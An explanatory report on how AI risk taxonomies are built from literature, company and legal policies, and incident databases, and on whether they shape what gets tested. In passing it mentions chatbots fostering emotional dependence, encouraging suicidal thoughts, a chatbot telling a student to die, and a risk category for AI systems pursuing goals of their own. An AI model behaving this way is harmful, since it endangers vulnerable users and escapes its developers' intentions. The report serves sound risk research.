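# How AI risk taxonomies are built and whether they shape what gets measured

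## What a risk taxonomy is and what it is used for

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the harms that artificial intelligence could cause, or for the causes of those harms. Some taxonomies have only a few broad categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues with guidance from over 100 experts, has three: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Others have dozens of entries on two or three levels. Companies, regulators and researchers use taxonomies to decide which dangers to look for, and people planning tests can easily overlook a risk that isn't listed. Taxonomies can also define the same term differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" only for effects that arise from changes in how people and institutions behave, rather than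 directly from what AI can do, whereas the European Union's AI Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of the models.

### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

Harm is the damage itself, to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that gives advice on building weapons. Risk is the possibility of harm, usually described by its likelihood and severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (Perset and Aranda, 2024), gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area, even though the chemicals are the same. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Perset and Aranda count only events that led to actual harm and classify near misses as hazards, so the number of incidents in any year depends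 partly on the definition used.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good test case for these terms because much about it is still disputed. Bengio and colleagues describe it as intense emotional need and craving, along with an unhealthy pattern of submission and either self-deception or persistent negative feelings. They cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With some 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. It is less clear whether the attachment harms them. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions (chatbots for emotionally engaging conversation) to more loneliness and less contact with other people. Others found less loneliness or no measurable effect. People with existing vulnerabilities also tend to use chatbots more heavily, which makes any correlation hard to interpret.

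Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and one user comes to consult it about everything and gradually stops seeing her friends. If a taxonomy lists "design for engagement", "overreliance on AI" and "social isolation" as categories, her case fits all three, because the first is a cause, the second a pattern of behaviour and the third a harm. Three coders could each file it under a different category and all be right, so the number of cases in each category would depend as much on the coders' habits as on what happened to users. The remedy is to classify each case separately by what caused the harm and by what the harm was, with one answer for each.

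*From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of companion chatbots by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), shows how much this can change a result. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and separated emotional overreliance (how a person relies on the chatbot) from relational harm (what happens to the person as a result). At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and evidence of harm appeared in 10.5%. A single category called "emotional dependence" could have produced either figure. Neither figure applies to chatbot users in general, because the participants were volunteers on companion apps, and a transcript shows only the harm that comes up in the conversation.

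Larger projects have met the same difficulty. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) pooled dozens of published frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository*. They could not fit lists of causes and lists of hazards or harms into one scheme, so they built two. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, similarly separates each risk from the mechanisms through which it occurs. For example, it lists leakage of sensitive information as a risk and puts its four mechanisms in a separate field. The auditors' tests cover two of the four, disclosure and memorization, and the separate field makes that gap easy to see.

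### Standards for a good classification

The most detailed account of what a taxonomy should be like comes from outside AI safety. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. They judged that nearly a third rested on intuition, that is, on whatever grouping made sense to the person proposing it. To replace this they began with a formal definition:

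T = {Dᵢ (i = 1, …, n) | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ (j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2)}}

A taxonomy T consists of n dimensions. Each dimension Dᵢ has at least two characteristics Cᵢⱼ, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. A dimension is in effect a question about every object, and its characteristics are the permitted answers. For every object to have exactly one answer to each question, the answers must not overlap and must together cover every object.

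This standard is hard to meet, and even respectable lists fail it. Perset and Aranda sort harms into four types: harm to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights and legal obligations; and harm to property, communities or the environment. They point out that violations of intellectual property may fall under either of the last two types, and that damage to democratic processes may count as disruption of infrastructure in one country and as harm to communities in another. The overlap matters little for their purpose, because an event needs only one type of harm to qualify as an incident. It would matter more in a comparison of how common the four types are.

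Nickerson and colleagues list five attributes of a useful taxonomy. It should be concise, with few enough dimensions and characteristics for a person to keep in mind; they mention seven dimensions, plus or minus two, as a possible rule. It should be robust, with enough dimensions and characteristics to tell objects apart, which limits how concise it can be. It should be comprehensive, meaning that it can classify all known objects or that it includes every dimension of interest. It should be extendible, so that people can add a dimension or characteristic when new kinds of object appear. And it should be explanatory, so that someone who knows where an object sits learns something about the object. They treat all five as necessary conditions. The only sufficient condition they could offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is circular.

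AI researchers have begun to apply these criteria. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies the people who might misuse openly released models and assesses its taxonomy against all five. As evidence of conciseness, it cites the taxonomy's six dimensions, which have 29 tiers in total. The taxonomy's designers made this assessment themselves.

Nickerson and colleagues also require every category to contain at least one object before a designer can stop work. This rule suits AI risks less well than the mobile phone applications on which they tried their method, where an empty category is probably a mistake. For AI risks, the choice of objects determines, before any sorting begins, whether the taxonomy can include an unprecedented harm. A taxonomy of incidents would have to drop a category for a catastrophe that has never happened, while a taxonomy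 of risks described in print could keep it.

### From cases upward or from concepts downward

Nickerson and colleagues' method starts with the taxonomy's purpose and its intended users. The purpose determines what they call the meta-characteristic, the most general property, from which all the others must follow. For example, someone classifying computers for buyers interested in speed will look at processors and memory. If the buyers care more about how they will work with the machine, the classification will be based on the interface instead, and neither taxonomy is more correct than the other.

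The designer can then work upward from cases or downward from concepts. To work upward, the designer collects some objects, notes which properties they share and which set them apart, and groups those properties into dimensions. Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated this with mobile voice calls, messaging and television. Calls and television happen in real time and messaging does not, which gave them one dimension. Television only delivers information to the user, while the other two carry it both ways, which gave them a second. They then added five more applications, including navigation and advertising, to see whether two dimensions were still enough. To work downward, the designer derives dimensions from theory or experience, looks for objects that have each characteristic, and reconsiders any dimension for which such objects cannot be found.

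A designer with plenty of data but little understanding of the field is better off starting from cases, while one who understands the field but has little data is better off starting from concepts. A designer with both has to judge which to start from, and one with neither should study the field before classifying anything. After each round, the designer checks whether the taxonomy meets the stopping conditions and, if it doesn't, does another round, possibly in the other direction.

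The advice is hard to follow for AI because the amount of data differs from one risk to the next. Many failures of existing systems have been recorded, but there may be only arguments about harms from systems more capable than today's. A designer who works only from cases will cover the existing failures well but may leave out the harms from more capable systems. One who works only from concepts may miss mundane failures that happen every week.

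### How the lists multiplied

Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 paper on pathways to dangerous AI, an early attempt, sorted the ways a system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by origin (human intent, human error, the environment or the system itself). In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted the risks of language models into six groups, listed in *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, an online catalogue of 26 taxonomies, as discrimination and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental damage. A 2022 revision separated observed risks from anticipated ones. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, divided catastrophic risks into four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion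 and model autonomy. By October 2026, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues could cite a count of at least 74 frameworks, containing 1,725 risks, in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). People keep designing new taxonomies because they find the existing ones inadequate. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), for instance, compares its 15 categories of workplace risk from AI agents with ten established classifications and concludes that none of the ten was designed for such risks, though anyone proposing a new taxonomy has an interest in finding gaps in earlier ones.

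People who build risk taxonomies take their categories from published literature, recorded incidents, expert judgement, and reasoning from first principles about how AI systems work and how they could go wrong. Many combine two or more of these sources.

### What people do with a taxonomy

One use of a risk taxonomy is to plan tests. An evaluation is any structured attempt to measure a property of an AI system, including user studies and red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring method. Test designers have to choose what the items cover, and a taxonomy gives them a ready set of categories. The dataset BeaverTails, for example, covers 14 areas of risk, from hate speech to animal abuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a similar process in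 safety engineering, where engineers first identify hazards and hazardous events, then assess, control and monitor the resulting risks. If they miss a hazard at the first step, they are unlikely to assess, control or monitor its risks later.

Taxonomies are also used to sort incidents, as in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents reported in the media. Another use is setting priorities, since experts must agree on which risks to rank before they can rank them. Taxonomies also help in writing rules. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage and document risks, and Golpayegani and colleagues built a machine-readable vocabulary for that documentation.

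When a law relies on a risk category, the way the category is defined can decide who gets protection. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, imposes safeguards on companion chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this category is drawn in the wrong place and that the law should clearly cover general-purpose assistants too. It reports a study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ordinary ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those who talked about personal matters, the preference for discussing such matters with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had a smaller effect of the same kind, and conversations on non-personal topics had almost none. A change in stated preference falls short of dependence and may not match what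 people go on to do, but the result is a reason to doubt that the risk is limited to companion apps.

Emotional dependence is also hard to test. Most safety tests score one response at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and a single comforting reply may be entirely appropriate. Any harm builds up over many conversations. A risk can therefore have a well-defined category and still have no benchmark. This raises two questions about AI risk taxonomies in general: whether the way people build a list determines what is on it, and whether the list determines what gets tested. If both are true, an early choice between, say, incident records and expert panels affects what developers measure years later. If the list doesn't determine what gets tested, testing follows something else, perhaps whatever is easiest to score, and a better list would change little by itself.

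## Building a taxonomy from published literature

One way to build a taxonomy is to pool published lists of risks. The builders collect the documents, copy each risk into a database and sort the entries. They are classifying descriptions of risks, so they miss any risk that nobody has written about or that appears only in places they don't look. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good example because Slattery and colleagues recorded most of their choices. They first released it in August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 documents, and have enlarged it several times since.

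### Finding the documents

The April 2024 search covered Scopus, an index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. It looked for English-language documents that combined terms for AI, for frameworks or reviews, and for risk, harm or hazard. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across sectors and locations. Frameworks for one industry, one kind of risk or one tool did not qualify, so a taxonomy of the harms of companion chatbots would probably have been excluded.

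The search and some early suggestions from experts yielded 17,288 records. Two researchers screened 7,945 of them with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject a record and moves the most promising ones to the front of the queue. They trained it on 264 records picked at random. They planned to stop once four conditions were met: they had screened more than a tenth of the records, they had screened at least twice as many as they expected to be relevant, the last 50 had contained nothing relevant, and four papers they already considered essential had turned up. Only three of those papers turned up. The program had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down, which Slattery and colleagues attributed to a bug. After they switched to a different machine-learning model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records.

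The check worked because the researchers already knew about the paper. It could not have revealed a relevant paper that nobody had thought to name, and 9,343 records remained unscreened. The researchers continued with the new model until another 50 records yielded nothing, then rechecked records they had rejected. They may well have missed few relevant papers, but the screening itself cannot show how many.

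The team read 91 documents in full and included 43, of which 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts' recommendations. By March 2025 people had recommended another 44 documents, 22 of which qualified, bringing the total to 65. Of these, 31 came from recommendations and only 21 from the systematic search. Recommendations are a good way to find reports that academic databases don't index, but people tend to recommend work from circles they know, and the team got some recommendations by writing to people whose documents it had already included. The team also seems to have relaxed its rule against single-topic frameworks, because the later additions include one document on harm to animals and another on interactions between AI systems.

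### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. The researcher chooses a published framework on a similar subject, turns it into a list of themes, and codes every item against the list. The researcher then looks for patterns among the items that don't fit, revises the framework to include them, and repeats the coding until the framework no longer needs to change.

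Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, used the method to review 20 studies of people's attitudes to aspirin, vitamins and other substances that might prevent bowel cancer. They started with a model of how women in a low-income South American country decided whether to take vitamins and minerals. They drew 14 themes from it, and much of the evidence fitted those themes. Very little fell under cost and access, probably because most of the studies came from richer countries. They also added factors that appeared in the evidence but not in the model, including age and gender.

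The method is fast because only items that don't fit the starting framework need slow interpretation. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, recommended it for urgent policy questions, where speed has to be weighed against completeness. The drawback is that the starting framework acts as a "lens", as Slattery and colleagues put it. Reviewers revise the framework only when an item fits nowhere, so an item that barely fits an existing theme leaves it unchanged. The method is therefore better at finding missing categories than at finding categories that lump different things together.

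Researchers can reduce their dependence on a single starting framework. In *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) reviewed employees' views on stop-smoking programmes at work, and searched separately for models and for the studies they would code. They found five equally relevant models and merged them all because they had no evidence favouring any one. Two reviewers then coded the studies independently. The MIT team, by contrast, took its starting frameworks from the documents it was about to code, and used one framework for each taxonomy.

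Some of the same researchers later built a taxonomy without starting from a published framework. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) went through 13 documents and collected 831 measures for reducing AI risks. They grouped the measures from four of the documents in several ways, such as by who would carry them out or which risk they addressed, and kept the grouping that fit the most measures. After three rounds of revision, the taxonomy covered 98% of the measures. They also tried extracting the measures with language models, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted entries, so people extracted them instead.

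### From six categories to seven

The repository's causal taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's scheme, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy, which classifies hazards and harms, began as the 2022 revision of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language-model risks, which grouped 20 risks into six areas. Slattery and colleagues chose it partly because it and two related papers were among the most cited in their collection. They also considered it one of the most comprehensive taxonomies, and Weidinger and colleagues had refined it over several publications.

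One researcher coded a first batch of 100 risks using the starting taxonomy. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The taxonomy had no category for systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions or for systems that pursue goals of their own. The team added a seventh category for such cases, along with subcategories for security, competitive pressure and governance failures.

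A second batch of 100 risks led the team mainly to reword labels, because many were written as if every AI system produced text. Lethal autonomous weapons had been a separate subcategory after the first round. The team dropped that subcategory in the second round, and the final taxonomy mentions these weapons only as an example under weapons and mass harm. The researcher then coded the remaining 577 risks, and the team split the subcategory for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because it mixed how a system behaves with what it can do. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" became a separate subcategory, which brought the total to 23. A later version added a 24th, for risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

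The category that the starting taxonomy lacked is now the largest of the seven, with 26% of the coded risks. This is good evidence that the method can repair even a large omission. However, the original six areas all survived, in the same order and under similar names. The procedure changed them only where the new material required it, so it never tested whether they were the best way to divide the subject. Choosing a much-cited taxonomy made the result familiar to people in the field, but it also gave Weidinger and colleagues influence at two points, since they supplied the initial categories and wrote three of the 65 documents sorted into them.

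An item can fit a taxonomy badly without forcing a revision. For example, the coders put the risks from the document on harm to animals under environmental harm. That keeps them in the database, but someone who reads only the list of subdomains would not learn that anyone had raised harm to animals.

Emotional dependence on chatbots has had a similar history. In the 2022 taxonomy, the closest entry covered human-like systems that lead people to overreliance and unsafe use. After the first round of coding, the label became "Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection". The final label is "Overreliance and unsafe use", but its definition covers emotional dependence and weakened social ties as well as misplaced trust in an AI system during a medical emergency. A test designer could therefore write a hundred questions about medical advice, none about emotional dependence, and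 truthfully report that the subdomain was covered.

### What the counts measure

The 65 documents contained 1,612 risk categories and subcategories, and Slattery and colleagues could place 1,409 of them in the domain taxonomy. For each domain, they report its share of these risks and how many of the documents mention it.

| Domain | Share of coded risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |
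| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |

The figures in the table are an imperfect measure of how much attention each subject received in these documents. They do not rank the risks by danger, because the database contains no information on how likely or severe any risk is.

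Counting risks can misrepresent how much attention a subject receives, because the count depends on how finely writers divide the subject. Only three documents discuss risks from interacting AI systems, but they list so many that these make up 3% of all risks. Competition between developers, which can push them to release unsafe systems, appears in about a fifth of the documents but makes up only 1% of the risks. Interacting systems therefore receive three times as much attention as competition when measured by risks, but about a quarter as much when measured by documents.

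Counting documents avoids this problem but treats each document as independent. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains, so the same list counts twice. Twenty of the 65 documents are narrative reviews of earlier literature, and seven are systematic reviews. A risk can therefore gain mentions as writers repeat one another, without any new evidence that it is serious. Twenty-five of the 65 documents do not describe their method in any detail, so it is often hard to tell where a document's list came from.

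The shares also depend on where the boundaries between categories fall. Each risk went into the single domain that seemed most relevant. Deliberate disinformation generally counts as malicious use, which is one reason misinformation comes last in the table. The biggest subdomain in the whole taxonomy, lack of capability or robustness, is part of AI system safety and accounts for 9% of all risks. AI systems that pursue their own goals account for 7%. The large share for AI system safety therefore doesn't mean that most writers worry about AI systems turning against people.

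Wording also affects the causal taxonomy. Coders followed each document's phrasing, so a risk described in a sentence beginning "the model generates" could be coded as caused by AI even if the writer blamed the developers. The nearly equal shares of risks attributed to AI (41%) and to humans (39%) therefore partly reflect how the documents were worded.

The figures also change when the collection does, so a category can make up a smaller share of risks without having become less dangerous. Between the first version and the 65-document version, misinformation fell from 7% of risks to 4%, although the share of documents mentioning it rose from 44% to 46%. Environmental harm rose from 2% of risks to 4%, and the paper on animals may have contributed.

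Low counts are just as hard to interpret. Only two documents mention the welfare and rights of AI systems. This could mean that the field has neglected the subject, or that most writers considered it and thought it too speculative to include. Slattery and colleagues describe such subjects as underexplored and suggest they may deserve more attention. A low count can be a reason to ask whether a risk deserves more attention, but answering that requires an argument about the risk itself.

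The strongest argument for pooling documents is that most of them cover little on their own. The median document addresses 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 19. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would miss two-thirds of the subjects that other frameworks raise. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, one of the repository's creators, described the repository as a starting checklist for noticing when organisations all concentrate on one risk and overlook others of similar importance. That use is reasonable as long as the judgement of importance comes from a source other than the repository.

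Slattery and colleagues present their taxonomy as a common starting point, expect many users to need something more specialised, and say that they may have given up some accuracy for clarity and simplicity. They acknowledge that it has the same blind spots as its sources, only eight of which define "risk" explicitly. The database also doesn't separate a cause, such as poor training, from the harm that results. One person extracted each risk and another coded it, which leaves room for error.

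The fourth version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in December 2025, added nine frameworks and has more than 1,700 coded risks, according to the project's *Repository Update* (2025). MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator*, a 2026 tool for exploring the data, still gives that figure. Two of the newest frameworks are analyses of recorded incidents, so real events reach the repository, but only after someone has classified them and published the classification.

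### Laws and company policies as source material

Relatively few of the documents in the repository come from the companies that build the most capable models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) started instead with rules written by companies and governments. Its sources were 16 policies from nine AI developers, mostly terms of service and lists of prohibited uses, and eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers went through every line by hand rather than use language models, which they feared would introduce errors.

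The researchers recorded each specific risk and then merged those that differed only in wording. OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of professions including law, medicine and accounting. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as shared categories, and accounting as a category found only in Google's policy. They then grouped the 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, and finally four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same categories.

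The count of 314 categories exaggerates the breadth of AIR 2024, because 132 of them come from combining lists. The researchers paired each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data to get 72 categories, and paired discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, to get another 60. When Slattery and colleagues coded AIR 2024 for their repository, it covered 11 of the 24 subdomains. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy covered 13 with only 20 risks, although the comparison favours it because the subdomains were developed from it.

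AIR 2024 defends fine detail on the ground that broad categories can hide disagreement. Every company policy it examined prohibited harassment. Across the policies it found 11 specific forms of harassment, such as threats and publishing someone's private details, but no company listed more than six. A comparison at the level of "harassment" would have shown complete agreement. The paper also argues that categories taken from existing rules are more practical for companies and regulators, and it calls the taxonomy a work in progress because the rules keep changing. OpenAI's 2024 policy, for instance, had dropped an earlier category on military uses and warfare.

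However, the source material leaves out many risks. Companies write lists of prohibited uses to limit what customers may do with a model, so they have little reason to include harm from their own decisions or from widespread ordinary use. None of the company policies covered the disempowerment of workers, although the 2023 US executive order on AI did. Many policies detailed attacks on computer security, while fewer dealt with overreliance on AI. Only Stability AI's policy specified non-consensual nudity, presumably because the company makes image generators and most of the others mainly offered language models. The number of policies that mention a risk therefore depends partly on what the companies sell.

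The selection rules for AIR 2024 also excluded the safety frameworks in which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI explain how they will test for dangerous capabilities, because those documents govern the release of models and do not prohibit particular uses. This was sensible, since the aim was to compare company prohibitions with legal ones. But these are the company documents most likely to discuss models that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could act on their own. Slattery and colleagues placed nothing from AIR 2024 under AI system safety, environmental harm or power centralization. Another coder might have decided differently in places, since AIR 2024 has a category for the unsafe autonomous operation of systems.

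Laws also have gaps, and they include categories that many people would not accept as risks, because a government may want to prevent criticism of itself as well as harm to its citizens. The binding requirements of the EU's AI Act covered only seven of the 45 mid-level categories. Adding the non-binding explanatory passages of EU law raised the number to 23. Chinese rules contributed categories such as subverting state power, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* notes that requiring companies to prevent some of these amounts to censorship.

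A much larger collection of governance documents has some of the same gaps. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort more than 950 documents into the MIT subdomains. In the preliminary results, AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort received the least coverage. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same collection, also lists power centralization among the five least covered subdomains. Published frameworks can fill some of these gaps, since 41% of the documents in the Risk Repository mention power centralization and 35% mention the devaluation of human effort. They add much less on AI welfare and interacting systems, which are rare in both kinds of source.

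## Building a taxonomy from recorded incidents

Another way to build a taxonomy is to collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm and group them, so that every category has at least one real case behind it. Most taxonomies built this way draw on three public databases: the AIAAIC repository, the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. All three databases depend mainly on the news. People submit reports to the AIID and its editors decide what to include, while the OECD uses language models to pick out incidents from news articles.

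### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise that an AI system was at fault. Someone has to record it, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media passes all six easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

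Companies are well placed to notice failures of their own systems, but they seldom report them publicly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of those 1,901 incidents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) similarly searched 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies and found seven that disclosed harm from AI, although 41.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk.

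Most of the risks that companies disclose are risks to themselves. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the kind of risk in the chatbot case both before and after it happened, but never the kind in the Turkish case. Mandatory reporting has not supplied the missing information either. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports.

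That leaves journalists as the main source, and they prefer stories that are surprising or controversial. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news to the AIID, and almost all of those reports are in English. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. Countries are also unevenly represented. In the sample of AIAAIC incidents that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined, 46.9% were from the United States and 5.9% from China.

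These biases also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. It describes the second effect as probably much larger. Changes in the number of recorded incidents are therefore weak evidence of changes in how much harm AI is doing.

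### From an entry to a category

Before anyone can classify an incident, an editor has to decide where it begins and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families suffered severe financial losses, many of their children went into foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. The editors could have created an entry for each family, but the database has a single entry for the whole affair. It also has a single entry for an offensive machine translation of a birthday greeting to the king of Thailand. Ranking categories by number of entries gives the two cases equal weight.

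*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the harm framework of Georgetown's CSET, which annotators can use to break such an entry into parts. Under the framework, an AI harm requires an AI system, an entity that was harmed, a harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. In the Dutch case, the system is the algorithm, the entities are the families, and the harms include their financial losses. The framework also separates harm events, which have happened, from harm issues, which could happen.

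CSET divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, such as an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly or has no physical effect, and annotators often find it hard to tell whether it occurred. The families' losses are tangible, while the discrimination against them would probably count as intangible. The AI Incident Database's version of the framework asks annotators to judge whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether AI was involved. Annotators can therefore agree that a family lost money even if they disagree about the algorithm's part in it.

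The direct link is usually the hardest element to establish. An annotator has to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and Paeth and colleagues warn that this may be impossible to know. News reports rarely contain the technical details, and the company may not have kept them. Annotators have also applied a taxonomy of the technical causes of failures to the AIID, and they handle this uncertainty by marking each cause as known or potential.

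Reading incidents this closely takes time. By 2024 the AIID had more than 750 incidents, and annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a language model to read the raw reports of an incident and assign it to categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal and domain taxonomies. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* now covers 1,600 incidents.

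The model also rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of them, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, come from CSET's work, according to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can receive high ratings for several kinds of harm and so count towards several totals. MIT reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, its ratings are based only on what the reports contain, so a rating of negligible can mean that a harm was trivial or that no report mentioned it.

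An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rated only one incident above negligible for direct environmental damage, although the MIT repository gives environmental harm its own subdomain. One likely reason is that writers worry about AI's total electricity and water use, which no single event causes.

### Harms that never become an incident

Job loss has the same problem. Suppose a freelance translator loses a few clients each year as they switch to chatbots. Her income falls by half over five years, but there is no single event for a journalist to report. Her clients switched to different chatbots, some of them might have left anyway, and none of the chatbots malfunctioned. An annotator could identify the person and the harm, but could not link the harm directly to a particular system. The loss would show up in statistics on translators' earnings, which incident databases don't collect.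 MIT acknowledges that its tracker cannot capture labour displacement because it rates individual incidents.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) draws on two incident databases whose definitions leave out gradual harms. Both define an incident as a single event, and one of them, the AIAAIC, adds that it must be sudden. These definitions cover a copyright violation by an image generator but not the gradual devaluation of artists' work. Li and colleagues chose not to infer such long-term effects from individual cases because they considered it too speculative. They also point out that people who use AI at work or in their studies without permission have a reason to hide it, so harms from that use may be common but unreported.

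Emotional dependence on a chatbot also develops gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone would report. None of its incidents includes a child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. A user who slowly stops seeing her friends will probably never appear in a database. If she killed herself and her family sued, her case might be recorded, but probably as a suicide rather than as emotional dependence.

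Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how much the databases miss, looking at conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. Most of the conversations probably didn't end in injury, and an incident database was never likely to include them. Even so, the gap is too large for the number of entries to be a useful measure of how often chatbots respond badly.

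The entries also give a misleading picture of the trend. The number of entries rose sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled, so the estimated share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The OECD monitor's raw results were even less reliable. It returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Some duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can be recorded as a new incident.

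Some slow harms get into the databases, usually after a lawsuit or a political crisis makes them news. The AIID also accepts some reports of harm to society as a whole, such as reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say these are among the hardest incidents to analyse, because it may be impossible to show that any individual was harmed.

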